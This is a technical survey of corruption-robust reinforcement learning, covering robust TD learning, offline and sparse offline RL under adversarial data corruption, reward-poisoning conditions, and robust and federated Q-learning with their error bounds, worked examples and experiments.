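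The factor comes from pooling. Robust-TD estimates b̄, whose entry for state s is π(s)R(s), so recovering R(s) in effect requires dividing by π(s). For the state with 0.5% of visits, this multiplies any error by 200. RUMEM's theorem allows an error of order √ε in every entry, however small π(s) is. The error in θ can then be of order √ε/ω, and its square of order ε/ω², or 40,000ε.

The loss occurs in the algorithm itself, not just in the proof. With ε set to 1%, RUMEM's buckets hold at most 8 products in the long run. About 96% of the buckets contain no visit to the rare state, so the median of the bucket means is 0. Robust-TD therefore treats every reward in that state as 0, with or without an attack. The same happens at ε = 0.5%, which the theorem covers.

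Filtering each state's rewards separately avoids this and removes one factor of 1/ω from the floor. Suppose the rare state's rewards have normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, each bucket holds 8 visits, and all the false rewards are huge and positive. The long-run estimate is then only 0.037σ too high.

Pooling can also work if the number of buckets suits each entry. False products in the entry for state s can come only from visits to s, so they make up a share επ(s) of the products, here 0.005%. Setting the number of buckets for that share gives buckets of about 1,700 products, with about 8 visits to the state in each. If the state's reward has no noise and nobody attacks, the estimate is about 4% too low instead of 100%. (These calculations are not in Maity and Mitra's paper.)

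No known lower bound shows that a floor of order ε/ω² is unavoidable, even under strong contamination. If ε is well below ω, the adversary can corrupt a share ε/ω of the rarest state's rewards. If rewards have variance ρ², this forces a squared error of order ερ²/ω in that state's mean reward, which has only one factor of 1/ω. If rewards instead lie in a range of width W, the squared error is of order ε²W²/ω², which has a second factor of 1/ω but also a second factor of ε.

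### A loss that grows with the dimension

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that must choose a policy from a stored dataset. Each record contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and the adversary may inspect all N records and replace any εN of them. The problem is a *linear Markov decision process*, in which expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a known d-dimensional feature vector of the state and action. Each episode lasts H steps. They proved that, in the worst case, a loss of order dHε relative to the best policy is unavoidable, even if the adversary changes only rewards.

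Two problems, each with one state and d = 100 actions, show why. Let ε be 0.001 and N be a million. At least one action, B, appears in at most 10,000 records, or 1% of them. In the first problem, another action, A, gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.05, and every other action always gives 0. The second problem is the same except that B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1, so B is the best choice.

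In the second problem, B's records contain about 1,000 rewards of 1, and the adversary's budget is just enough to change them all to zeros. The data then look as they would in the first problem. Choosing A loses 0.05 per step in the second problem, and choosing B loses 0.05 per step in the first. Even a learner that mixes A and B loses at least 0.025, or dε/4, per step in one of the problems. Under Huber contamination, about 999 of the 1,000 rewards would remain unchanged, and the learner could easily tell the problems apart.

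Choosing how to collect the data does not help, because some action always makes up at most 1/d of the records. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the adversary does not need to see the data. It only needs to know how often each state and action occur, because the damage comes from exposing some rewards to corruption more than others.

They also give a method that nearly matches the lower bound when the data cover all directions of the features. It works backwards from the last step of the episode, fitting each step's values with a regression that is robust to outliers. If the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance is at least ξ, which plays the role of ω here, the loss from corruption is at most of order (σ+H)H²ε/ξ, where σ measures the sub-Gaussian reward noise. Since ξ is at most 1/d, this at best matches the lower bound in d and ε, and it has more factors of H. The guarantee is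 useful only if ε is below ξ. Otherwise the adversary can corrupt all the data in the least observed direction, as in the opening example. The published version by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) reports that ordinary regularised least squares is robust enough if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

### What carries over to policy evaluation

Zhang and colleagues left open whether the dimension also matters for evaluating a policy offline. Their construction partly answers this by showing that the factor d is unavoidable if the policy relies on actions that the data seldom contain. The policy that always takes B earns nothing in the first problem and 0.1 per step in the second, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.05, or dε/2, per step in one of them.

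When TD(0) learns from data that the evaluated policy itself produced, as it normally does, the answer depends on how we measure the error. The table gives upper limits for ordinary TD(0) with one feature per state, when all rewards, genuine or corrupted, lie in a range of width W. The numbers are for W = 1, γ = 0.9, ε = 1% and a rarest state that gets 0.5% of visits.

| Error in the values | Random corruption | Chosen corruption |
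|---|---|---|
| Average over states, by frequency | εW/(1−γ) = 0.1 | εW/(1−γ) = 0.1 |
| Root mean square, by frequency | εW/(1−γ) = 0.1 | √ε W/(1−γ) = 1 |
| Largest for any state | εW/(1−γ) = 0.1 | W min(1, ε/ω)/(1−γ) = 10 |

The limits for chosen corruption follow from the change η(s) in each state's average reward. No change exceeds W, and the average of |η(s)| over states is at most εW. The average of η(s)² is therefore at most εW², and the bound on the values for a limited attack gives √ε W/(1−γ). (The calculation is not in either version of the paper.)

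An adversary that concentrates on rare states thus has little effect on the average value but can ruin the estimate for a single state. With d states, the rarest has a frequency ω of at most 1/d, so ε/ω is at least dε. This matters if the estimates are used to find the value of a rare state, such as a machine close to failure.

### Why the learner has to know ε

Zhang and colleagues proved that when the data lack full coverage, no method can do well on both clean and corrupted data unless it knows ε. Suppose 1% of the records concern action 1 and the rest concern action 2. Action 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise, while every record of action 1 shows a reward of 1. Either the data are clean and action 1 is better, or action 1 always gives 0 and the adversary has falsified all its records. A method that succeeds on every clean dataset must choose action 1, but if those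 records are false, its expected reward per step is 1/2 lower than if it had chosen action 2.

A learner given ε = 1% can calculate that the adversary could have produced all the evidence for action 1, so it chooses action 2. Zhang and colleagues' method generalises this caution by subtracting from each estimated value a penalty that grows with ε and with the scarcity of similar data. It then competes with any policy that the data cover reasonably well, but its loss is of order √ε instead of ε. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye and Yang, 2023) measures corruption by its total amount ζ over n episodes. In linear problems, corruption adds a term of order dζ/n to the loss of the paper's method, which matches the lower bound when the data cover one good policy. This method also requires ζ as an input.

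Caution of this kind helps less in policy evaluation, because the learner cannot switch to a safer action. If it has to estimate the reward of action 1, knowing ε lets it answer 1/2 instead of 1, which only halves the worst-case error.

A similar argument applies to TD(0) under Huber contamination. If the false rewards come from fixed distributions with finite variance, the contaminated stream could also be a clean stream from another problem. A method whose error vanishes on every clean problem with finite variance therefore converges to the same wrong vector θ̃* as ordinary TD(0). This is why the growing limits of clipped TD and ROPE fail. A method that resists a constant share of false rewards must have a lasting error on some clean problems, and ε determines how large that error must be.

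### Sparse features and limited budgets

The factor d is a serious problem when there are more features than records. Tran, Nika and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, assume that only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions, though the learner does not know which. The adversary may rewrite a share ε of the trajectories. With full coverage, their method's loss from corruption is of order H³s√ε/ξ, compared with H³√d ε/ξ for the earlier methods under the same scaling of the features. The data it needs grows with s and only logarithmically with d.

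Ignoring constants, the new bound is smaller than the earlier one only if ε exceeds s²/d, which is 1% for s = 10 and d = 10,000. Tran and colleagues suspect that better sparse regression would improve the new bound. The bound can also still depend on the dimension d through ξ, which is 1 for independent random features of ±1 but at most 1/d if each state-action pair has its own feature.

When the data cover only one good policy, penalties for individual states and actions become too large. The relevant features are unknown, so each penalty has to allow for the worst possible set of them. Tran and colleagues avoid this by fixing a policy first, evaluating it cautiously from the starting state only, and then improving it. The loss is of order H³√(κsε), where κ measures how poorly the data cover the good policy. This version uses a regression that is too slow for large problems. A faster regression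 replaces √ε with ε^(1/4), which raises that factor from 0.01 to 0.1 at ε = 0.0001. Even with the faster regression, one step of the method has no known efficient solution.

An adversary may also face a limit on the total size of its changes. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) characterises when such an adversary can make an online learner adopt a chosen target policy. An attack counts as successful if the total size of its changes grows more slowly than the number of episodes and the learner follows the target in nearly all of them. In linear decision processes, this is possible exactly when some change to the reward parameters makes the target's actions strictly better than the alternatives in every state the target visits, while leaving the rewards of the target's actions unchanged. Whether such a change exists can be checked by solving a convex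 optimisation problem.

The condition works because the adversary doesn't need to corrupt any rewards while the learner follows the target. If no such change exists, shared features make the problem resistant to attack, and the corruption needed grows in proportion to T even against a standard learner with no defence. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the condition on learned linear representations of common benchmarks, where it separated the vulnerable cases from the resistant ones, but it gives no guarantee for the original, nonlinear environments.

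In policy evaluation, attacks of this sort cannot succeed with only a small total change to the rewards, because the learner's estimates do not affect which states it visits. If the changes to the rewards add up to C over T steps, the average of φ(s_t)r_t moves by at most C/T. When T is large, an estimate of θ computed from averages then moves by at most about C/(ω(1−γ)T). A lasting error therefore requires a total change proportional to T, though a smaller change per step is enough when ω is small.

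### When transitions are false too

False transitions corrupt A_t, which Robust-TD does not filter. If the learner sees the current state correctly but sometimes receives a false next state, the damage is limited when each state has its own feature. Reporting state u instead of s′ then has the same effect as adding γ[V(u) − V(s′)] to the reward, where V is the learner's value estimate. The limits in the table therefore apply with W equal to γ times the range of V. In the machine example, if 1% of next-state readings falsely show a jam, the value of a running machine falls from 8.59 to 8.48.

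In their 2026 paper on batching, Maity and Mitra allow random corruption of both rewards and next states. They warn that errors from false next states can build up, because each estimate is used to compute later ones. But estimated values have a known range, so averages of them have an error of order ε instead of √ε. Their guarantee covers a table with one value for each state and action. Zhang and colleagues' method keeps its value estimates within a known range for the same purpose, and it tolerates false states, actions and next states as well as false rewards.

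Shared features make false transitions more dangerous, because they can destroy the pull toward θ*. Since no feature vector is longer than 1, falsifying a share ε of the next states changes Ā by at most 2γε in norm. The pull has strength ω(1−γ), so it certainly survives if

ε < ω(1−γ)/(2γ)

The error in θ is then at most 2γε‖θ*‖/(ω(1−γ) − 2γε). For ω = 0.005 and γ = 0.9, the condition requires ε below about 0.03%. The bound holds whether next states are corrupted at random or an adversary chooses which to corrupt.

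Above this limit TD(0) may diverge. Suppose there is one feature, equal to 0.05 in an ordinary state and 1 in a rare state that accounts for one visit in 10,000. Each state is independent of the previous one, and γ is 0.9. With clean data Ā is −0.00034, so TD(0) converges. If 1% of next-state readings falsely show the rare state, Ā becomes +0.00009, and the estimates grow without bound even though every reward is genuine. Robust-TD would also diverge, because it uses the same A_t.

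Filtering A_t would not solve this, because its entries already lie in a known range, so false readings cannot be detected as extreme values. If the learner also receives false current states, it credits genuine rewards to the wrong features, and b̄ changes too.

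## Robust Q-learning and what it gives back to policy evaluation

Christopher Watkins's Q-learning algorithm estimates the values of the best policy instead of a given one. It keeps an entry Q(s,a) for every state s and action a. This entry estimates the discounted reward from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. Each step changes one entry:

Q(s_t,a_t) ← (1−α) Q(s_t,a_t) + α [ r_t + γ max Q(s_{t+1},a′) ], with the maximum over actions a′

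If every state has only one action, there is nothing to maximise over. Writing V(s) for Q(s,a) then gives

V(s_t) ← V(s_t) + α [ r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) ]

This is TD(0) with one feature per state. Any fixed policy fits this form if we count its choice of action as part of the transition probabilities. Guarantees for robust Q-learning therefore also cover policy evaluation with a table of values, although this reduction is not in the robust Q-learning papers discussed below. These guarantees bound the largest error of any entry, ‖Q_T − Q*‖_∞, with probability 1−δ, whereas Robust-TD's guarantee concerns the expected squared error.

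### An attack that reverses the best action

Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, showed that false rewards can make the error of ordinary Q-learning arbitrarily large. Their example has five states, but the attack touches only the first. There, action L earns d and action R earns −d, and both lead to equally good futures. With probability ε, the adversary replaces the reward for L with −C and the reward for R with C, where

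C = ((2−ε)d + κ)/ε

The average observed rewards become −d − κ for L and d + κ for R. Both entries are therefore wrong by 2d + κ, and the adversary can choose any κ > 0. For example, with d = 1 and ε = 0.01, setting C = 899 makes the averages −8 for L and 8 for R.

Much smaller attacks matter when the learner has to choose an action. In this example, R looks better than L once C exceeds 99, at which point the error in each entry is only about 1.

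### Filtering with a simulator

The 2024 algorithm is *synchronous*, meaning that a simulator supplies a reward and a next state for every state-action pair in each iteration. Ordinary Q-learning uses these to form an empirical Bellman operator, a one-sample estimate of the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Maity and Mitra's robust operator keeps the sampled next state but replaces the latest reward with a trimmed mean of all past rewards for that state-action pair. The algorithm also caps the trimmed mean at a threshold.

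The adversary is a strong one. It sees everything and may rewrite all the rewards in chosen iterations, as long as these never exceed a share ε of the iterations so far. For ε below 1/16 and genuine rewards between −r̄ and r̄, Maity and Mitra prove that

‖Q_T − Q*‖_∞ ≤ ‖Q₀ − Q*‖_∞/T + Õ( r̄/((1−γ)^(5/2) √T) ) + O( r̄√ε/(1−γ) )

The bound contains no factor for rare states, even though the adversary is strong. The simulator supplies the same number of rewards for each state-action pair, so the adversary can falsify at most a fraction ε of the rewards for any pair.

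Clipping and averaging do better than the filter when rewards have a known range, so the filter is more useful in the paper's extension to rewards with unlimited range and finite variance. The same bound holds there if r̄ is the larger of the limits on the mean and the standard deviation.

### Learning from one trajectory

Maity and Mitra's asynchronous version, posted in September 2025 and presented at ICML in 2026, does not need the simulator. The learner follows a policy that takes every action with positive probability, and it observes one state-action pair per step. It keeps a separate list of rewards for each pair and filters only the list for the pair just visited. The false rewards follow the Huber model.

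Let λ_min be the long-run frequency of the rarest pair. With one action per state, it equals ω. For independently drawn states, the proof by Maity and Mitra gives an error of at most

‖Q₀ − Q*‖_∞/T + Õ( σ₁/(λ_min^(3/2) (1−γ)^(5/2) √T) ) + O( ρ√ε/(λ_min(1−γ)) )

where ρ bounds the standard deviation of the genuine rewards and σ₁ also covers their means. The paper takes both limits to be at least 1. The last term depends on ε but not on the size of the false rewards. It matches the lower bound for Q-learning, which is of order ρ√ε/(1−γ), except for the factor 1/λ_min.

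Maity and Mitra attribute this factor to the rarest data, as they do for Robust-TD, but here a more careful count, which is not in the paper, removes it. Their proof sums the filter's error in an entry over all steps, with weights α(1−αλ)^(t−k), where λ is the frequency of the entry's state-action pair. These weights sum to as much as 1/λ. But the entry changes only when the learner visits that pair, which happens in a fraction λ of the steps. Counting only those steps reduces the sum to about 1 and the floor to order ρ√ε/(1−γ). A rare state then takes longer to learn but does not raise the floor.

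The machine's rewards have no noise, so with separate lists the trimmed mean is exact once each list is long enough. The estimates then approach the true values with or without an attack. This holds even when 100 is added to every reward, the case in which Robust-TD misranks the two states.

### When the scale of the rewards is unknown

The basic asynchronous algorithm needs σ₁ to set its threshold. A second version replaces σ₁ with t^p, where the user chooses a whole number p of at least 1. After a burn-in period, the threshold is

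G_t = C t^p ( √(4 log(8/δ₁)/(3λ_min t)) + √ε ) + t^p

where δ₁ is the failure probability given to the filter. The run has up to three phases:

1. During the burn-in, the threshold is zero, so the algorithm treats every reward as zero while it fills the lists.
2. If t^p is still below σ₁ afterwards, the threshold may reject accurate estimates. The damage is limited because this phase ends at step σ₁^(1/p), and an estimate that passes the threshold cannot be much larger than σ₁.
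3. Once t^p exceeds σ₁, the threshold is loose enough to accept every estimate for which the filter has worked.

With σ₁ = 1,000 and p = 5, t^p first exceeds σ₁ at step 4. Not knowing σ₁ introduces a factor of at most σ₁^(1/(2p)) in the term that vanishes with T, and a factor of about √p from a much smaller δ₁, but it does not change the error floor.

Maity and Mitra suggest values of p between 5 and 10, but a higher p also lengthens the burn-in. For the machine, with a run of 10 million steps on one trajectory and δ = 0.01, the burn-in is about 2.25 million steps for p = 1 and 4.7 million for p = 5. Even during the shorter burn-in, t would exceed any σ₁ below 2.25 million, so p = 1 is the better choice here.

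### The inequality behind the proof

The growing threshold complicates the proof. The accumulated noise from random next states forms a *martingale*, a running total whose next change has mean zero given the past. If no change is larger than c in absolute value, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality guarantees that after n changes the total has drifted by at most c√(2n log(2/δ)) with probability at least 1−δ.

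The inequality requires a limit that always holds. With a threshold of order t^p, the only such limit on the entries of Q is of order T^p/(1−γ), and the resulting bound grows with T. But the entries exceed order σ₁/(1−γ) only if the filter fails, which is very unlikely.

Maity and Mitra therefore use a refinement that Shamir and Spencer proved in 1987 for a problem about random graphs. Suppose each change is at most c with probability 1−r and at most b in every case, with b√r ≤ c. Then with probability at least 1 − δ − 2n√r, the drift is at most

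√(32nc² log(2/δ)) + nb√r

For example, with n = 10,000, c = 1, b = 1,000,000, r = 10⁻¹⁶ and δ = 0.01, the ordinary inequality gives a limit of about 330 million because it has to use b, while the refined one gives about 1,400.

The proof constructs a second martingale that copies the first but skips any change larger than c. It stops if the chance, given the past, of a large change ever exceeds √r. Until then, skipping shifts the mean of the next change by at most b√r, and the construction subtracts this shift. The second martingale's changes are never larger than 2c, so the ordinary inequality applies to it. The two totals differ by at most nb√r unless a large change or a stop occurs, and the probability of either is at most 2n√r.

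This explains the choice of δ₁, which is proportional to 1/T^(2p+3). This choice makes √r small enough to cancel the factor T^p in b. Since δ₁ appears only inside logarithms, such a small value has little downside.

### Comparison with Robust-TD

To handle a single trajectory, Maity and Mitra again keep only every τ-th observation and reuse the coupling argument from RUMEM. Robust-TD skips data only in its filter and still updates θ at every step, whereas the Q-learning version makes no update at all on the observations it skips. For the machine and the run above, τ is 93, so the algorithm ignores 92 of every 93 transitions, even though they are genuine.

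| | Robust-TD | Robust Q-learning on one trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Values | linear in K features | one entry per state and action |
| Limits on reward mean and variance | required | not required |
| ε and mixing time | required | required |
| Frequency of rare data | requires ω | requires λ_min |
| Term that vanishes, as an error | √(τK/T)/(ω(1−γ)) | √(τ/T)/(λ_min^(3/2)(1−γ)^(5/2)) |
| Error floor | σ₁√(Kε)/(ω(1−γ)) | ρ√ε/(λ_min(1−γ)) |
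| Stored data | K products per step | one reward every τ steps |

The table omits logarithms and the factors for the size of rewards and values in the vanishing terms. For Robust-TD, those factors include ‖θ*‖, which can grow as 1/(1−γ), so the powers of 1−γ are not directly comparable.

The floors are easier to compare because, in a table with K states, the length of the error vector is at most √K times its largest entry. The stated Q-learning bound therefore implies Robust-TD's floor with ρ in place of σ₁, and the more careful count also removes the factor 1/ω.

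Neither algorithm uses a fixed amount of memory. In a run of 10 million steps on the machine, robust Q-learning stores about 108,000 rewards. Maity and Mitra propose online robust estimators to reduce memory use.

The Q-learning filter trims a share of at least 12ε from each end of the data, so it cannot be used if ε exceeds 1/24, or about 4%. This limit is still looser than the 1/192 that Robust-TD's proof requires.

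### What could carry over to linear features

The growing threshold does not require a table, but part of its proof does. In a table, each update replaces an entry with a weighted average of its old value and a target, so no entry ever exceeds the largest accepted reward estimate divided by 1−γ. With shared features, a single update can push θ away from the solution, so there is no comparably small bound without projection.

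Robust-TD may not need the refined inequality, because its guarantee concerns the mean squared error. A small enough δ would make the product of the squared threshold and the failure probability negligible. The bound on the Markov bias would still need reworking, because it currently relies on a threshold that does not grow.

Separate lists for each state are harder to transfer, since a list is useful only if the learner visits its state often. They do extend to *state aggregation*, which assigns each state to one group and gives all states in a group the same value. TD(0) then needs only the average reward in each group, so the learner can keep one list per group. Even when rewards are noiseless, the filter is no longer exact, because the rewards in a list now vary between states. With general features, such as the single feature equal to 0.5 in state A and 1 in state B, rewards contribute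 to θ with different weights and there are no natural groups to filter.

### Experiments

In the main experiment, Maity and Mitra used a grid world with 25 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.7. Mean rewards were between 0 and 10, and the noise had variance 5. The adversary injected −10,000 with probability 0.001, 0.005 or 0.01. In averages over 100 runs, ordinary Q-learning had large errors, while the robust version settled near Q*. They saw the same contrast with 50 states and 20 actions under an attack of −100,000. They set the constant C in the threshold to about 100.

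A test without false rewards is more informative about heavy tails. Its noise followed a scaled Student's t distribution with variances from 1 to 10. Ordinary Q-learning became noticeably less accurate, while the robust version remained stable.

They also ran three standard games, with corruption probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for selected events:

| Game | Genuine reward | False reward | Training episodes |
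|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, reaching the goal | 1 on average | −10 to −10⁹ | 90,000 |
| CliffWalking, stepping off the cliff | −100 on average | 10 to 10⁵ | 80,000 |
| Taxi, delivering the passenger | 20 on average | −10 to −10⁶ | 80,000 |

In CliffWalking, false rewards of 1,000 at a rate of 0.1 make the average reward for stepping off the cliff positive. A learner can then collect high rewards in training while following a bad policy. Maity and Mitra therefore tested the learned policies for CliffWalking and Taxi in uncorrupted games, where the robust versions again did better.

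The corruption rates in these games are far above 1/24, so the filter cannot have run with both the printed settings and the true ε. In most of the experiments, the false rewards were far outside the genuine range. As in the tests of Robust-TD, there is no comparison with simple clipping.

### False agents instead of false rewards

Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication*, consider M agents that learn the same task with their own simulators and report to a server. A share ε of the agents may send anything. The honest agents average many sampled transitions before each report, and the server combines the reports by median-of-means. The error is of order

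( 1/√(MT) + √ε/√T ) / (1−γ)^(5/2)

up to logarithms, with a number of communication rounds that grows only as log(MT). There is no error floor because the honest agents' reports become more alike as each agent collects data, which leaves the adversarial agents less room to mislead the server. This depends on the honest agents receiving genuine rewards. If a share ε of every agent's rewards were false, their reports could agree on the wrong values, and the floor would return.
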